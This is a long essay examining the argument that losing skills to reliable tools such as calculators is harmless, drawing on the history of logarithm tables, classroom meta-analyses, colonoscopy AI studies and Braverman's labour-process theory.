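# When losing a skill to a reliable tool is harmless: the calculator objection

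## The argument from calculators and logarithms

The calculator objection holds that people need not worry when a reliable tool takes over a mental skill, because the pocket calculator did this without harm. Before the mid-1970s, engineers and scientists multiplied long numbers with logarithm tables or slide rules. Pocket calculators then took over the job and the skill almost disappeared. The usual account is that nobody is worse off. Today the argument is mostly made in disputes about artificial intelligence, where the skills in question include writing, programming and scientific research.

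The argument answers a worry much older than calculators. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells how the god Theuth brings his invention of writing to the Egyptian king Thamus and promises that it will help people remember. Thamus replies, in Harold North Fowler's 1914 translation, that it "will produce forgetfulness" in its users, who will stop exercising their memory. In the story, Theuth also invented arithmetic and calculation.

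The comparison with calculators reached the AI debate within months of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT in late 2022. In April 2023, the software developer Simon Willison used the phrase "calculator for words" as practical advice, explaining that language models are good at reworking text the user supplies but unreliable for looking up facts (*Think of language models like ChatGPT as a “calculator for words”*, 2023). That June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told students in Tokyo that ChatGPT was "sort of like a calculator for words" and that schools would have to change how they teach and assess (The Japan Times, 2023). At Harvard the next year, he called the old reaction to calculators overblown and made fun of the idea that mathematics teaching would end once nobody computed a sine by hand (Harvard Gazette, *Did student or ChatGPT write that paper?*, 2024). He does grant a difference of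 degree, describing AI as "a more extreme version" of the adjustment to calculators, with more extreme benefits (quoted in Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, *The calculator analogy*, 2026).

### Multiplying 2.37 by 48.6

Few people under sixty have used a table of logarithms, so the lost skill needs explaining. The logarithm taught in schools is the power to which 10 must be raised to give a number, so the logarithm of 100 is 2 and the logarithm of 1000 is 3. To multiply two powers of ten, you add their exponents, so the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of the numbers multiplied. John Napier, the Scottish mathematician who published the idea in 1614, wanted to escape what he called the "slippery errors" of long multiplication (quoted in Stoll 2006, *When Slide Rules Ruled*).

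To multiply 2.37 by 48.6 with a four-figure log table, which covers only numbers from 1 to 10, the user first rewrites 48.6 as 4.86 × 10. The table gives the digits after the decimal point, 3747 for 2.37 and 6866 for 4.86. The user works out the whole-number part from the power of ten, which is 0 for 2.37 and 1 for 48.6. The two logarithms are therefore 0.3747 and 1.6866, and their sum is 2.0613. A second table, of antilogarithms, gives 1.152 for 0.0613, and the 2 means two powers of ten, so the answer is 115.2. The exact product is 115.182. Examiners once routinely expected schoolchildren to do this. Underground Mathematics' *Log tables* reproduces a question from a 1952 O-level paper that combines a cube, a square and a division, all to three significant figures.

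Multiplying with logarithm tables took four skills. The user had to look up the right entries, since a slip of one column (2.38 for 2.37) changes the answer from 115.2 to 115.7. They then had to add the logarithms and place the decimal point by keeping track of their whole-number parts. A careful user also judged whether the result was plausible. Since 2 × 50 is 100, an answer of 115.2 looks right, while 11.52 or 1152 must be a mistake.

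A slide rule removed the need to look up logarithms and add them, because sliding one logarithmic scale along another adds the two lengths. It could not place the decimal point. For this sum, a user would read the digits 1-1-5 and have to decide whether they meant 11.5, 115 or 1150. Chamberlain (1998), in *Slide Rule Decimal Point Location Methods*, found that most engineers who regularly used the instrument settled this by glancing at the problem or by rounding. For 32.6 × 58.9, they would round to 30 × 60, get 1800, and read the digits 192 as 1920. The slide rule therefore kept two of the four skills and combined them, since nobody could finish the calculation without estimating its size.

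Stoll emphasizes that the slide rule's missing decimal point reminded competent engineers to check their results, and he reports that engineers of the 1950s still miss the days when calculation went together with comprehension. These accounts are fond recollections. He also records the slide rule's drawbacks. A standard one gave about three digits, the shortcuts that engineers adopted to suit it could hide gross errors, and they built walls thicker and aeroplane wings heavier than necessary to be safe.

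The pocket calculator also places the decimal point for the user, displaying 115.182 in full. Hewlett-Packard's HP-35, the first pocket scientific calculator, went on sale in 1972, and three years later Keuffel & Esser, a leading maker of slide rules, shut down its engraving machines. Of the four skills, only judging whether an answer is plausible is left to the user, who can skip it. Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, observes in *LLMs are not calculators* (2025) that estimation was always a different ability from computation and that calculators never supplanted it. He seems right about the ability, but slide rule users had to practise estimation several times an hour and calculator users do not, so it is unclear how many of them still estimate anything.

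People using any of these instruments still had to decide to multiply 2.37 by 48.6. Voinea and colleagues divide work with a tool into input, transformation and output, and argue that a calculator automates only the transformation. In their example of splitting a restaurant bill, the calculator does the division, but the diners must know which figure is the total and why division is the right operation.

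### Terms

*Offloading* is handing a mental task to a tool or to another person. People who used logarithm tables were already doing it, since somebody else had computed the logarithms. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill, by a person or by a whole occupation, after a tool or a reorganisation of work takes over the task. Offloading can happen without deskilling, as when an accountant uses a calculator all day but can still do long division. Engineering as an occupation lost the skill of using logarithm tables, but its younger members did not lose it themselves, since most people alive today never learned it.

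*Execution skill* is the ability to carry out the task oneself, here multiplying 2.37 by 48.6 to get 115.2. *Detection skill* is the ability to notice that a result is wrong without redoing the whole task. Suppose someone types 2.73 instead of 2.37. The calculator shows 132.678, which is close enough to a rough estimate of 100 to seem plausible. But the last digits of 2.37 and 48.6 are 7 and 6, and 7 × 6 ends in 2, so the exact product must also end in 2, and 132.678 cannot be right. This check takes a second and requires much less skill than long multiplication. Detection skill is useful even with a flawless calculator, because the user can still enter the wrong numbers.

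*Fallback competence* is a person's or group's ability to do or check the work without the tool. Unlike the two skills just defined, it can belong to a profession or a country even when most of its members lack the skill.

### The objection as premises and a conclusion

Stated in full, the objection runs as follows.

1. Pocket calculators took over hand computation, and most people no longer have the skill.
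2. That loss was harmless.
3. Losses of this kind, in which a reliable tool takes over a skill, are harmless.
4. Letting a given new tool take over a given skill would be a loss of this kind.
5. So that loss would be harmless too.

If premises 3 and 4 are true, the conclusion follows. Premise 2 is open to some doubt. Jackson allows that the people who worried about calculators may have been right and that losing any basic skill could have effects nobody can trace, though he adds that studies suggest calculators improved problem solving for many pupils. Most critics accept premise 2 and object to the step from 2 to 3, that is, from "this loss was harmless" to "losses of this kind are harmless".

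The calculator objection generalises from one case. Defenders can add a few more, because, as Voinea and colleagues note, the abacus, the logarithm table and the slide rule each provoked fears of dependence. A run of false alarms is some evidence that the next alarm is false. But all these tools do arithmetic, where every question has one right answer that is easy to check, so their history is weak evidence about a tool that drafts a legal brief or reviews a literature.

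The argument then depends largely on what "this kind" means. If it covers any skill and any tool that usually works, premise 4 is easy to satisfy, but a record made up of arithmetic aids cannot support premise 3. If it covers only tools that share whatever made the calculator safe, premise 3 is hard to deny, but establishing premise 4 requires showing that the new tool shares those features. It is easy to argue for the narrow version of premise 3 and then apply the broad one. Willison's use of the phrase avoids this problem because he was explaining what language models are good for and drew no conclusion about the loss of skills.

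### Three conditions

Critics of the comparison mention several features that may have made the calculator safe. Willison relays the writer Andy Baio's objection that a calculator, unlike a language model, always gives the same answer to the same input. In *Generative AI is not a ‘calculator for words’*, the linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro (2025) points out that 888 ÷ 8 has one correct answer and that a calculator does not invent things.

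Repeatability is not enough, though, because a printed table with a misprint repeats the error to every reader. Critics attach three conditions to the objection that matter more: someone has verified the tool, users can detect its failures, and some people can still do the work without it. The logarithm table, usually mentioned only in passing, is a good test of each condition.

Verifying a tool means showing, by proof or testing, that it does what it should. A full statement of the correct output for every input is called a specification. The specification for a logarithm table is undisputed, because mathematics fixes every entry to any number of decimal places, but published tables still contained errors. *Charles Babbage's Table of Logarithms (1827)* (Campbell-Kelly, 1987) explains that for almost three hundred years all published tables descended from two, which Henry Briggs and Adriaan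 Vlacq computed in the 1620s. Later compilers copied, corrected and shortened them. Michael Taylor's tables of 1792, among the most reliable of their time, had nineteen known errors, most of them serious. In one case, a printer put loose type back wrongly in Vlacq's tables, and the resulting error spread to several later books.

When Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed early calculating engines, published his own table of logarithms in 1827, he had an existing French table reset and compared the proofs with other tables instead of recomputing the values. According to the website History of Information, his readers went through the proofs nine times, and only nine errors came to light in the first edition. This was a great improvement, but the tables he compared were related, so an error they had all inherited would have passed every reading. Babbage knew the danger, and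 in the same year he published a *Notice respecting some errors common to many tables of logarithms*. Because copies can share mistakes, agreement between them is weak verification, and strong verification needs a source without the same mistakes.

For two centuries people relied on logarithm tables that nobody had fully verified, with little obvious harm. Part of the reason is that errors in the tables could be detected. Suppose a printer swaps two digits and gives the logarithm of 2.37 as 0.3477 instead of 0.3747. Our product comes out as 108.2, which is too close to a rough estimate of 100 to look wrong. But the entries on either side are 0.3729 and 0.3766, and the column should rise steadily, so a reader who glances at them will notice the mistake. With logarithms, the errors that are hard to see tend to do little damage. An error in the last place, such as 0.3749, is much harder to spot,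 but it leaves the answer at 115.2.

A *silent error* is a wrong output with no sign that it is wrong. In a logarithm table, silent errors are mostly small, but in other tools they may not be. Jackson says that the validity of a language model's answer may depend on what it leaves out, and that errors of omission are hard to check. His students insisted that a programming framework lacked certain features that a quick search would have found in the documentation.

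The condition of fallback competence is the easiest to exaggerate. In 1975 some teachers feared that children would be unable to count if their calculator batteries went dead, a worry that applied to every child. Critics of the objection can require only that someone, somewhere, can still do the work. That was true in Babbage's day. In Paris, Gaspard de Prony had directed nearly a hundred mathematicians and human "computers" who calculated a new set of logarithms. Campbell-Kelly reports that the result stayed in manuscript and that no published table is known to derive from it, but it existed, and there were people who knew how to make another.

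The other two conditions also depend on such competence. Only someone who can compute a logarithm independently can say whether a table is right, and only someone who knows that the entries should rise steadily will notice one that does not. Very few such people may be enough. The older skill also helped produce the electronic calculator. Robert Ragen told Stoll that he designed the Friden 130, one of the first transistorised models, entirely on his slide rule. Some years later, several Apollo crews carried slide rules towards the moon as backup calculators.

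## The case that the loss is harmless

Defenders of the calculator objection can cite classroom experiments as well as the fate of the slide rule. Starting in the 1970s, researchers spent decades testing whether teachers who feared the pocket calculator were right. Their results are the best evidence for premise 2, that the loss did no harm, though they support it less directly than people tend to assume.

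### Calculators in the classroom

In a typical experiment, two groups of pupils studied the same mathematics, one with calculators and one without, and then took a test. Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, pooled 79 reports of such work, covering kindergarten to the last year of school. He and his supervisor, Donald Dessart, published the analysis in a journal in 1986, and people usually cite that version.

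Each experiment used its own test, so the raw scores cannot be averaged directly. A meta-analysis therefore converts every result into an effect size, which is the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.3 means that the average pupil with a calculator outscored about 62% of pupils without one. Hembree extracted 529 effect sizes, some for achievement and some for attitudes to mathematics.

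A good score on a test taken with a calculator shows that the pupil and the device together can do arithmetic. To find out whether the calculator has damaged the pupil's own skill, the examiner has to test the pupil without it. Hembree kept the two kinds of test separate. On the tests without calculators, pupils of average ability who had used calculators in lessons did better than those who had not, both in plain exercises and in problem solving. Pupils of high and low ability neither gained nor lost.

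The exception was Grade 4, when American children are nine or ten, where sustained calculator use appeared to damage basic skills. This may be because children of that age are still practising long multiplication and division, so a calculator displaces practice they still need. The result could also be due to chance, since an analysis that looks at a dozen grades separately can easily turn up an odd one. When Brian Smith later pooled 24 studies from 1984 to 1995, he found no significant effect in either direction for grades 4 to 6.

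Aimee Ellington published a similar analysis of later studies in 2003. An earlier version of her analysis gives separate figures for computation, meaning plain calculation. On tests that allowed calculators, pupils who had learned with them led by 0.32 in mixed-ability classes and by 0.51 among low-ability pupils. With pencil and paper only, the lead in mixed classes shrank to 0.08, too small to distinguish from no difference, while low-ability pupils kept a lead of 0.30. High-ability pupils fell behind by 0.31, but results varied so much across studies that she offered this figure only as a description. The use of graphing calculators, which do more of the work than simple ones, was associated with a loss of 0.27 in pencil-and-paper computation, though just two more studies finding no effect would have made that result statistically insignificant.

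Voinea and colleagues review four meta-analyses, including those of 1986 and 2003, and conclude that calculators generally maintained or slightly improved learning and caused no global erosion of skill. Pupils who learned with calculators and sat exams without them gained little but lost nothing. The largest gains came where teachers built lessons around the calculator instead of using it for drill or for checking answers. The conclusion that there was no "global" erosion allows for exceptions in Grade 4 and among the clever pupils in Ellington's figures, but it seems a fair summary for the average pupil.

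So the teachers who expected arithmetic to collapse were wrong. But this supports the calculator objection less than it seems to, because Hembree's pupils used calculators alongside traditional teaching and were still learning to calculate by hand. They had offloaded some of the work without losing the skill. Premise 2 is about people who have lost the skill or never had it, such as an engineer who cannot multiply without a machine, and none of the 79 reports follows anyone like that.

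The experiments also provide little evidence on long-term effects. Ellington found only four results on whether pupils retained their pencil-and-paper skills. They averaged a loss of 0.14, with a margin of error from a loss of 0.39 to a gain of 0.11. On estimation, which slide rule users had to practise, Hembree's results favoured calculators but were not statistically significant, and Ellington had too few results to analyse.

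English guidance to schools combines calculating by hand with using a calculator. *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the research on pupils aged 9 to 14. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's summary, *EEF publishes new review of evidence on Maths teaching*, the review concluded that primary pupils should use calculators regularly but not every day, and that older pupils should use them more often so that they learn to decide when a calculator is worth using. The foundation also suggests teaching pupils to estimate the answer to a difficult sum before they key it in. A defender of the objection can accept all this for schools and still ask what an adult who always has a phone to hand loses by forgetting long division. The answer depends on what people achieve with the tool.

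### Appiah's kinds of deskilling

In *The Age of De-Skilling*, an essay for The Atlantic, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah (2025) makes a more careful version of the calculator objection. He grants that AI is deskilling people and asks which losses matter. Sailors replaced reading the stars with the sextant, and later replaced the sextant with satellite navigation. Motorists no longer need to set their own ignition timing. He argues that each time, individual skill declined and overall performance improved.

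Appiah thinks most deskilling is benign in the long run. Some skills vanish with the equipment they served, as Morse code did with the telegraph lines. He counts others as drudgery, such as scrubbing laundry by hand and doing long division on paper. He also mentions a neuroscientist who drafts grant proposals with a language model and who would not mind getting worse at writing them, since the neuroscientist sees them as a performance that funders demand and not as science. This example is more contentious than the laundry, because some scientists find out what is wrong with a plan by writing it down.

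Deskilling can also be democratizing when it lets more people do a job. Appiah takes his example from the sociologist Richard Sennett, who visited a Boston bakery in the 1970s and again in the 1990s. On the first visit, Greek men judged the bread by eye and nose, burned their arms on the ovens and strained their backs. On the second, a mixed group of men and women ran the ovens from a screen. They were no longer really bakers, and their labour was cheaper. Appiah thinks a chatbot that drafts ethics-board paperwork widens access in the same way for scientists who struggle with English. The experienced workers' losses and the newcomers' gains are both real, so whether deskilling counts as harmless depends on which group one considers.

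He does not extend this tolerance to every case. In what he calls erosive deskilling, people rely too much on tools and their basic mental or perceptual abilities waste away, with no compensating gain. A system can then lose skills that it seldom needs but must have when something breaks, though he thinks it may be enough for a few people to keep them. In what he calls constitutive deskilling, people lose capacities such as judgment, imagination and empathy, which he regards as part of being human. People who learned to frame their questions to suit a system, and to choose from its menu of plausible answers, would have shallower conversations and tolerate ambiguity less well, even if they made no spectacular mistakes.

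These categories are useful for sorting losses that have already happened, but they are harder to apply in advance. A loss counts as erosive only if nothing makes up for it, and people usually disagree about whether anything does. Constitutive deskilling raises a further difficulty, because if judgment is valuable in itself, better results from the person and the tool together cannot compensate for losing it, and measuring output will not settle the matter. Anyone who thinks mental arithmetic is part of human judgment could object to the calculator on the same ground. Appiah evidently doesn't think so, and few people do, but he does not say which skills count as part of judgment.

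Appiah argues that for ordinary work we should compare people who use a tool with people who do not, since most modern work is collaborative anyway. People who worry about deskilling instead picture an individual who has lost a skill, such as a doctor who misses tumours when the AI is switched off. Appiah's comparison favours the calculator, because an engineer with one is much faster and more accurate than an engineer with a slide rule, and nobody hires engineers to work without either.

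### The colonoscopy evidence

Appiah's main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to look for growths in the large bowel that could turn into cancer. AI systems can now flag suspicious spots in the video. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* compared doctors' unaided work before and after they got used to such a system. The share of unaided examinations in which they found precancerous growths fell from about 28% to 22.4%. Appiah says they had used the AI for three months.

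The computing magazine Communications of the ACM pairs this study with a warning that people who stop maintaining a skill may find it gone when it matters most. Appiah considers the study alongside an analysis of pooled data from 24,000 patients, in which AI assistance raised detection by roughly 20%. He reasons that more detection means fewer missed cancers, so a gastroenterologist who refused the tool out of pride would be irresponsible. Both positions are consistent with all the figures, because the magazine's warning is about how well doctors perform alone and Appiah's argument is about how well patients fare.

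The two figures are in different units, which hides a gap in Appiah's argument. The fall is in percentage points, while the 20% rise is most naturally read as a proportion of the detection rate. If assistance adds a fifth to the doctors' original 28%, they reach about 34% with the AI. The hospital is then well ahead, since it could lose the tool for half of all examinations and still average 28%, midway between 34% and 22%. But if assistance adds a fifth to a doctor's current unaided rate, a doctor who has slipped to 22.4% reaches about 27% with the AI, slightly below the 28% the same doctor managed alone at the start.

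Appiah says that the combination is plainly beneficial even if clinicians become a little less sharp. That holds in the first calculation but not the second. The calculations only illustrate the problem, because their detection rates come from different hospitals, but they show that the most useful number to know would be the assisted detection rate of doctors who have relied on the AI for a long time. A short comparison of assisted and unassisted examinations could show a large benefit from the tool even while the doctors' own contribution was shrinking. The first calculation may well be closer to the truth, because a system that flags growths the doctor would have overlooked should make up for at least part of a lapse in attention.

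The Lancet study was also observational, meaning that the researchers compared results before and after the AI arrived and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without it. Patients, workloads and staffing can change between two periods. Examinations done without the AI after it arrives may also differ from the rest, for instance if doctors prefer to use it on higher-risk patients. Any of these could lower the unaided detection rate without anyone losing a skill.

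Even if the AI caused the whole fall, a detection rate cannot show what changed in the doctors. They might have become worse at recognising growths, or they might have kept that ability but got into the habit of waiting for the software to flag something, which may be quicker to reverse. Three months of exposure is also too short to show whether the decline would level off or continue. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to work with or without the AI for many months, test both groups with and without it, and test them again after a period of unaided work.

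The study is better evidence against complacency than the calculator experiments because it concerns experienced people getting worse at a skill they already had. The loss fits Appiah's categories poorly. By his definition it is not erosive if patients are better off overall, but it uses up a reserve of skill, which is the danger he associates with erosive deskilling. Hospitals have to judge how often the software will be unavailable and who will be on duty when it is.

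### Framing the question and reading the answer

Appiah's comparison treats a tool as a partner whose contribution can be added to the human's. Voinea and colleagues ask which parts of the work the tool takes over. They answer the calculator objection by arguing that a calculator takes over only the step from input to output, whereas a language model can suggest what the question should be, carry out the reasoning, and return an answer that already seems to contain its own interpretation and justification.

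A diner who photographs a restaurant bill and asks a language model what everyone owes can let the model determine whether to split the bill equally, whether the person who drank only water should pay less, and whether service is already included. The model may get the arithmetic right and still divide the bill unfairly, without anyone at the table having thought about fairness.

Voinea and colleagues describe two other differences that make this kind of handover tempting. A calculator gives a bare number, which the user still has to interpret, while a language model gives polished prose that looks finished. A language model's answer is also harder to check. A calculator's answer is right if the user has entered the right sum, but a well-formed request to a language model can still produce a fluent and misleading reply. They use the idea of an affordance, an action that a tool makes easy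 and so encourages. A spellchecker lets people correct their spelling, but over the years they may also learn not to think about spelling while they write. A language model might have the same effect on the whole process of working something out.

A defender of the calculator objection can reasonably reply that people need not keep the framing and the interpretation for themselves, since they have always handed those stages to other people. A patient with a pain leaves it to the doctor to decide what the question is, find the answer and explain it. Voinea and colleagues concede that a student with a calculator can still ask classmates to define the problem or to say whether the answer makes sense. Appiah notes that Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem using results that he trusted but had not reproduced, and that programmers in a 2024 study who used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant,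 spent less time writing code and more time assessing it. On this view, the division of work between people and tools changed when calculators took over multiplication, and it can change again.

In principle this seems right. The three-stage analysis shows that a language model can take over more of a task than a calculator does, but taking over more is not in itself harmful. In each of the defender's examples, someone outside the handover can object. The patient knows whether the pain has gone and can see another doctor, and other mathematicians check proofs. Calculator users have a similar safeguard, because they set up the sum, know what the answer is for and may notice when it makes no sense. When one system frames the problem, solves it and explains the result, a mistake in the framing carries through to the explanation, which will make it sound reasonable. So the line between what people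 do and what the tool does can be drawn anywhere, provided that someone keeps enough of the task to tell when the rest has gone wrong.

How much skill people need to keep seems to vary with the task. In an experiment described in Appiah's essay, researchers asked people and AI systems to sort pictures of similar birds and to spot fake hotel reviews. People were better than the AI at sorting the birds, and the two together did better than either alone. The AI was better at spotting fake reviews, and people who saw its suggestions overruled it too often, which made the result worse. The best division of labour for fake reviews might therefore leave the human out, which is the strongest form of the calculator objection. The partnership worked for the birds because the people were already good at the task, and Appiah accepts that "collaboration presupposes competence".

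Someone who lets a tool do every stage of a task from the start may never learn the skill, a problem usually called never-skilling. Early evidence on students is more encouraging. Voinea and colleagues cite four meta-analyses of language models in education that found moderate to large gains in achievement, although most of the experiments lasted only weeks and did not test the students again later. They also cite Lu and colleagues (2024), who found that students who revised AI-written drafts showed stronger critical thinking than students who wrote alone.

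Voinea and colleagues' own proposals amount to deliberately changing how work is divided between people and tools. In one of their examples, a teacher lets students use a language model to explore ideas for an essay but not to generate it. The students must submit a short plan explaining how the model influenced their choice of angle, write the key sections in their own words, check at least one claim or source, and discuss the essay afterwards. Voinea and colleagues therefore disagree with the defenders less than the dispute over calculators suggests. Both sides accept that the division of work can change, but they disagree about whether it will end up somewhere sensible without deliberate effort.

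The classroom evidence modestly favours Voinea and colleagues on that point. Appiah describes a randomised trial in a Harvard physics course in which students learned more, and faster, from a custom-built AI tutor than from an active class with a skilled instructor. The tutor gave hints instead of answers, and the students knew they would take an in-person exam without it. As a caution, he also mentions a study of Turkish high-school students that found no real gains from a tutoring bot. Similarly, the calculator experiments found the largest gains in lessons that teachers had designed around the device. A student who opens a general-purpose chatbot the night before an essay is due has no such guidance from a teacher.

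## Deskilling, upskilling and polarization: the debate in labour-process theory

Students and engineers can usually decide whether to use a calculator, but in a factory or an office the employer mostly chooses the tools, and may choose them because they make workers cheaper or easier to manage. Harry Braverman argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that employers had been removing skill from work for those reasons. Sociologists debated the book for decades, and much of the evidence on whether new technology lowers or raises the skill that work requires comes from this "labour process debate".

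### Braverman's argument

Braverman starts from the fact that a worker cannot hand over a day's work in advance. The employer instead buys the worker's capacity to work for an agreed time, which Karl Marx called *labour power*. How much work the employer gets for the money depends on what the worker does in that time. A machinist who knows better than the employer how long a part ought to take can largely decide how much gets done. Employers therefore have a standing reason to control how people work. Working for an employer became the norm only recently. Braverman estimates that perhaps four-fifths of Americans were self-employed in the early nineteenth century, and only about a tenth in 1970.

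He then turns to the division of labour. A tinsmith with an order for many funnels makes a pattern, cuts out all the pieces, and then rolls and solders them in batches. This is quicker than finishing one funnel at a time, and he still does every step himself. An employer can instead give each step to a different person, who never learns to make a funnel. Adam Smith attributed the gain to practice, the time saved by not switching tasks, and the machines that are easier to invent for simple tasks. In 1832 Charles Babbage pointed out another saving, which does not depend on anyone working faster. A craftsman who makes the whole article must be skilled enough for the hardest step, and he earns a craftsman's wage for the easy steps too.

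An account of American meatpacking that Braverman quotes shows how finely an employer can divide work by skill. The plants had more than thirty specialties and twenty rates of pay, from 16 to 50 cents an hour, and only a 50-cent man cut the most delicate parts of the hide. Suppose a job takes ten hours, of which one needs a 50-cent man and nine need only a 20-cent man. If the skilled man does it all, the labour costs $5.00. If the employer splits the job, the labour costs $2.30, though the work still takes ten hours. Braverman calls this way of cutting labour costs the Babbage principle. By Babbage's figures, making pins with only all-round craftsmen would likewise have more than doubled the wage bill.

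The 20-cent man learns nothing about hides from his nine hours of simple work, and the plant now needs fewer people who know how to cut them. Defenders of dividing the work this way say that it saves scarce skills for the tasks that need them. Braverman thinks this is mostly an excuse, because the division destroys all-round skill and so helps create the scarcity.

Marx observed that an architect, unlike a bee, imagines the building before putting it up. Braverman calls the imagining *conception* and the building *execution*, and he stresses that in human work one person can conceive what another executes. Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who founded "scientific management" in the late nineteenth century, made it a policy to separate the two. By Taylor's count, a machinist at a lathe had to judge twelve variables, including the hardness of the metal, the shape of the tool,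 the depth of the cut and the speed. Starting in 1880, he ran between 30,000 and 50,000 tests over twenty-six years to find the best combinations, cutting up more than 800,000 pounds of iron and steel. He put the results into a device he called a slide rule, and his machinists had to follow the instructions it produced.

Both the engineer's slide rule and Taylor's stored somebody's calculations, but they differed in who used them and on whom. The engineer still had to place the decimal point and judge the answer, whereas Taylor's slide rule replaced the lathe operator's judgment.

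Braverman sums up Taylor's method in three principles. Managers collect what workers know and reduce it to rules, move the planning from the workshop into their own office, and tell each worker what to do, how to do it and how long to take. Taylor wrote openly that his system would reach its full possibilities only when men "of smaller calibre and attainments" ran almost all the machines, because such men were cheaper.

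Deskilling also gave managers control, since a worker who does not know how long a job should take cannot easily argue about it. Taylor's best-known story is about a labourer he called Schmidt, who loaded pig iron onto railway cars at Bethlehem Steel. The gang had averaged 12½ tons a man per day at $1.15. Schmidt lifted, walked and rested when a man with a watch told him to, and he loaded 47½ tons for $1.85. His pay rose by 60%, while the labour cost of a ton fell from about nine cents to about four. The figures are Taylor's own and he was advertising his system, but they show what he wanted employers to admire. Taylor took over only the decision when to rest. Braverman uses the case because the job involved so little skill, yet management gained so much control over it.

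### Who decides, and who keeps the knowledge

Braverman's argument bears on the second premise of the calculator objection, that losing hand calculation was harmless. The objection assumes that everyone lost the skill at once, whereas Braverman asks who decided that a skill should be eliminated and who held the knowledge afterwards.

The calculator case is reassuring because engineers wanted the device, anyone who regretted the change could relearn long multiplication from a school arithmetic book, and no office took over the knowledge of multiplication and used it to set engineers' hours. Taylor's machinists had no such choice, and the planning department now held knowledge that had plainly been partly theirs. Taylor told a House committee that the improved bricklaying methods of his associate Frank Gilbreth must have occurred to bricklayers many times over the previous four thousand years.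 He also granted that many workmen were clever enough to develop a science of their own trade, but said management should do it because the workmen lacked the time and money.

A defender of the calculator objection might answer that this is a complaint about wages and power, and that if Taylor's employers had shared the gains fairly, losing the skill would have mattered no more than losing the ability to calculate with logarithms. This is partly right, since much of the harm Braverman describes would shrink if workers owned the planning office. But workers also used the skill to bargain, and losing it weakened their claim on the gains. Output figures cannot show whether such a loss was harmless, because output can rise while the people who lost the skill become poorer or easier to replace.

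Separating planning from production also affects fallback competence. Braverman writes that once planning had moved away, workers, and often their immediate supervisors, carried out production "more or less blindly". A factory can keep all the knowledge it needs in its planning department and still have nobody at the machines who would recognise a bad instruction.

### Worker resistance

Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) reports that many sociologists of labour dismissed Braverman's book, and that some readers accused him of nostalgia for artisans' work, a charge he had tried to answer in the book's introduction. John Bellamy Foster, in his introduction to the 1998 edition, lists without sympathy the complaints that Braverman overstated deskilling and understated reskilling, ignored how workers felt and fought, and too readily assumed that Taylor's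 methods had prevailed.

The economists Andrew Friedman and Richard Edwards are the critics best known for stressing resistance. If workers can strike, slow down or leave, managers cannot simply impose the arrangement that would be cheapest in theory, and may have to leave skilled people some discretion in return for their cooperation. Braverman's own material supports this more than his conclusions do. Taylor planned the pig-iron job to avoid a strike, and he warned that foremen would need stiffening before they insisted on his instruction cards. He wrote that the workmen were used to settling the details themselves, and that many were close friends of the foremen and thought they knew the business just as well.

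Braverman scorned later schemes to make jobs more varied. One bank in Indiana had tellers sort returned cheques between customers and cut its staff from 123 to 104, and a worker said that there was now "never a dull moment". Braverman reads this as cost-cutting presented as a benefit to workers. The staff cuts support his reading, but the worker may also have been sincere, and one more routine task changes skill little either way. The objection from resistance seems right in a limited form. Employers have a motive to deskill, but whether they succeed depends on the labour market, unions and the work.

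### The case for upskilling

When Braverman wrote, most social scientists believed the opposite. Gallie (2012), in *Skills, Job Control and the Quality of Work*, describes how the economist Clark Kerr and his colleagues expected skills to rise as technology grew more sophisticated. The sociologist Robert Blauner argued in 1964 that alienation had risen until the assembly lines of the early twentieth century, then fallen as industries automated. Census tables seemed to support this optimism by showing semi-skilled operatives replacing unskilled labourers, as did the rise in American workers' median schooling from 10.6 years in 1948 to 12.4 by the end of the 1960s.

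Braverman's criticism of these figures is the most careful part of his book. In the 1930s an official named Alba Edwards created the category of operative for people who tended machines, then applied it to earlier censuses, back to the turn of the century. Analysts called operatives "semi-skilled", so every worker who moved from a shovel to a machine counted as more skilled, regardless of the skill needed to run it. A driver who switched from a team of horses to a lorry was reclassified from unskilled to semi-skilled. Yet a study of one car company found that 65% of the workforce had learned their jobs in less than a month. Employers had also begun to ask for diplomas because so many applicants had them, and a study of 125 branches of a New York bank found that the branches with better-educated staff performed worse.

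This shows that the census could not prove upskilling, but it does not prove deskilling. It also leaves Braverman open to the objection, associated with the sociologist Paul Attewell, that skill is partly a social label. Braverman concedes that handling horses might have counted as no skill when most people grew up doing it, and that today it would be a rare accomplishment. He measures skill by the craft apprenticeship of four to seven years. Some of that time went on learning, but a long apprenticeship can also keep newcomers out of a trade, so its length is not a pure measure of difficulty either.

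Later researchers asked workers directly. Gallie (1991), in *Patterns of Skill Change*, complained that sociologists had argued for years with almost no representative data, and used a new British survey to test whether work was being upskilled, deskilled or polarized. His study and the other large ones from the mid-1980s found that the strongest tendency by far was a marked rise in skill requirements. TrainingZone's *The Changing Face of Work Skills* describes surveys from 1986 to 2006, the last covering 4,800 workers, which found that fewer jobs were open to people without qualifications and more needed computer skills, though change slowed in the final five years.

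Henseke, Felstead and colleagues, in *Skills Trends at Work in Britain*, found from a 2017 survey that growth in the demand for skills had slowed since 2012 and in some areas reversed. Literacy and numeracy had become less important at work, and graduate-level jobs had not expanded significantly. A simple story of new machines removing skill does not fit the decline in numeracy, because calculators had been widespread for decades and the report describes technical change as faltering in the same period. La Vie des idées (2023), a French review, still credits Braverman with showing that optimistic talk about new technology conceals a "degradation of work" that continues today.

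The surveys are better evidence than the census labels, though Braverman's point about diplomas applies to any measure based on qualifications. The survey results are strong evidence against a general law of deskilling, but the years after 2012 are also evidence against one of upskilling.

### The pulp mills

The social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff studied a case that fits neither side of the debate neatly. Appiah recounts her visits in the 1980s to pulp mills in the southern United States that were moving to computer control. Operators had judged the pulp by whether it felt slick or sticky. Now they sat in air-conditioned rooms and watched numbers on screens. They needed what Zuboff called "intellective" skill, the ability to reason from data about a process they could no longer see or feel.

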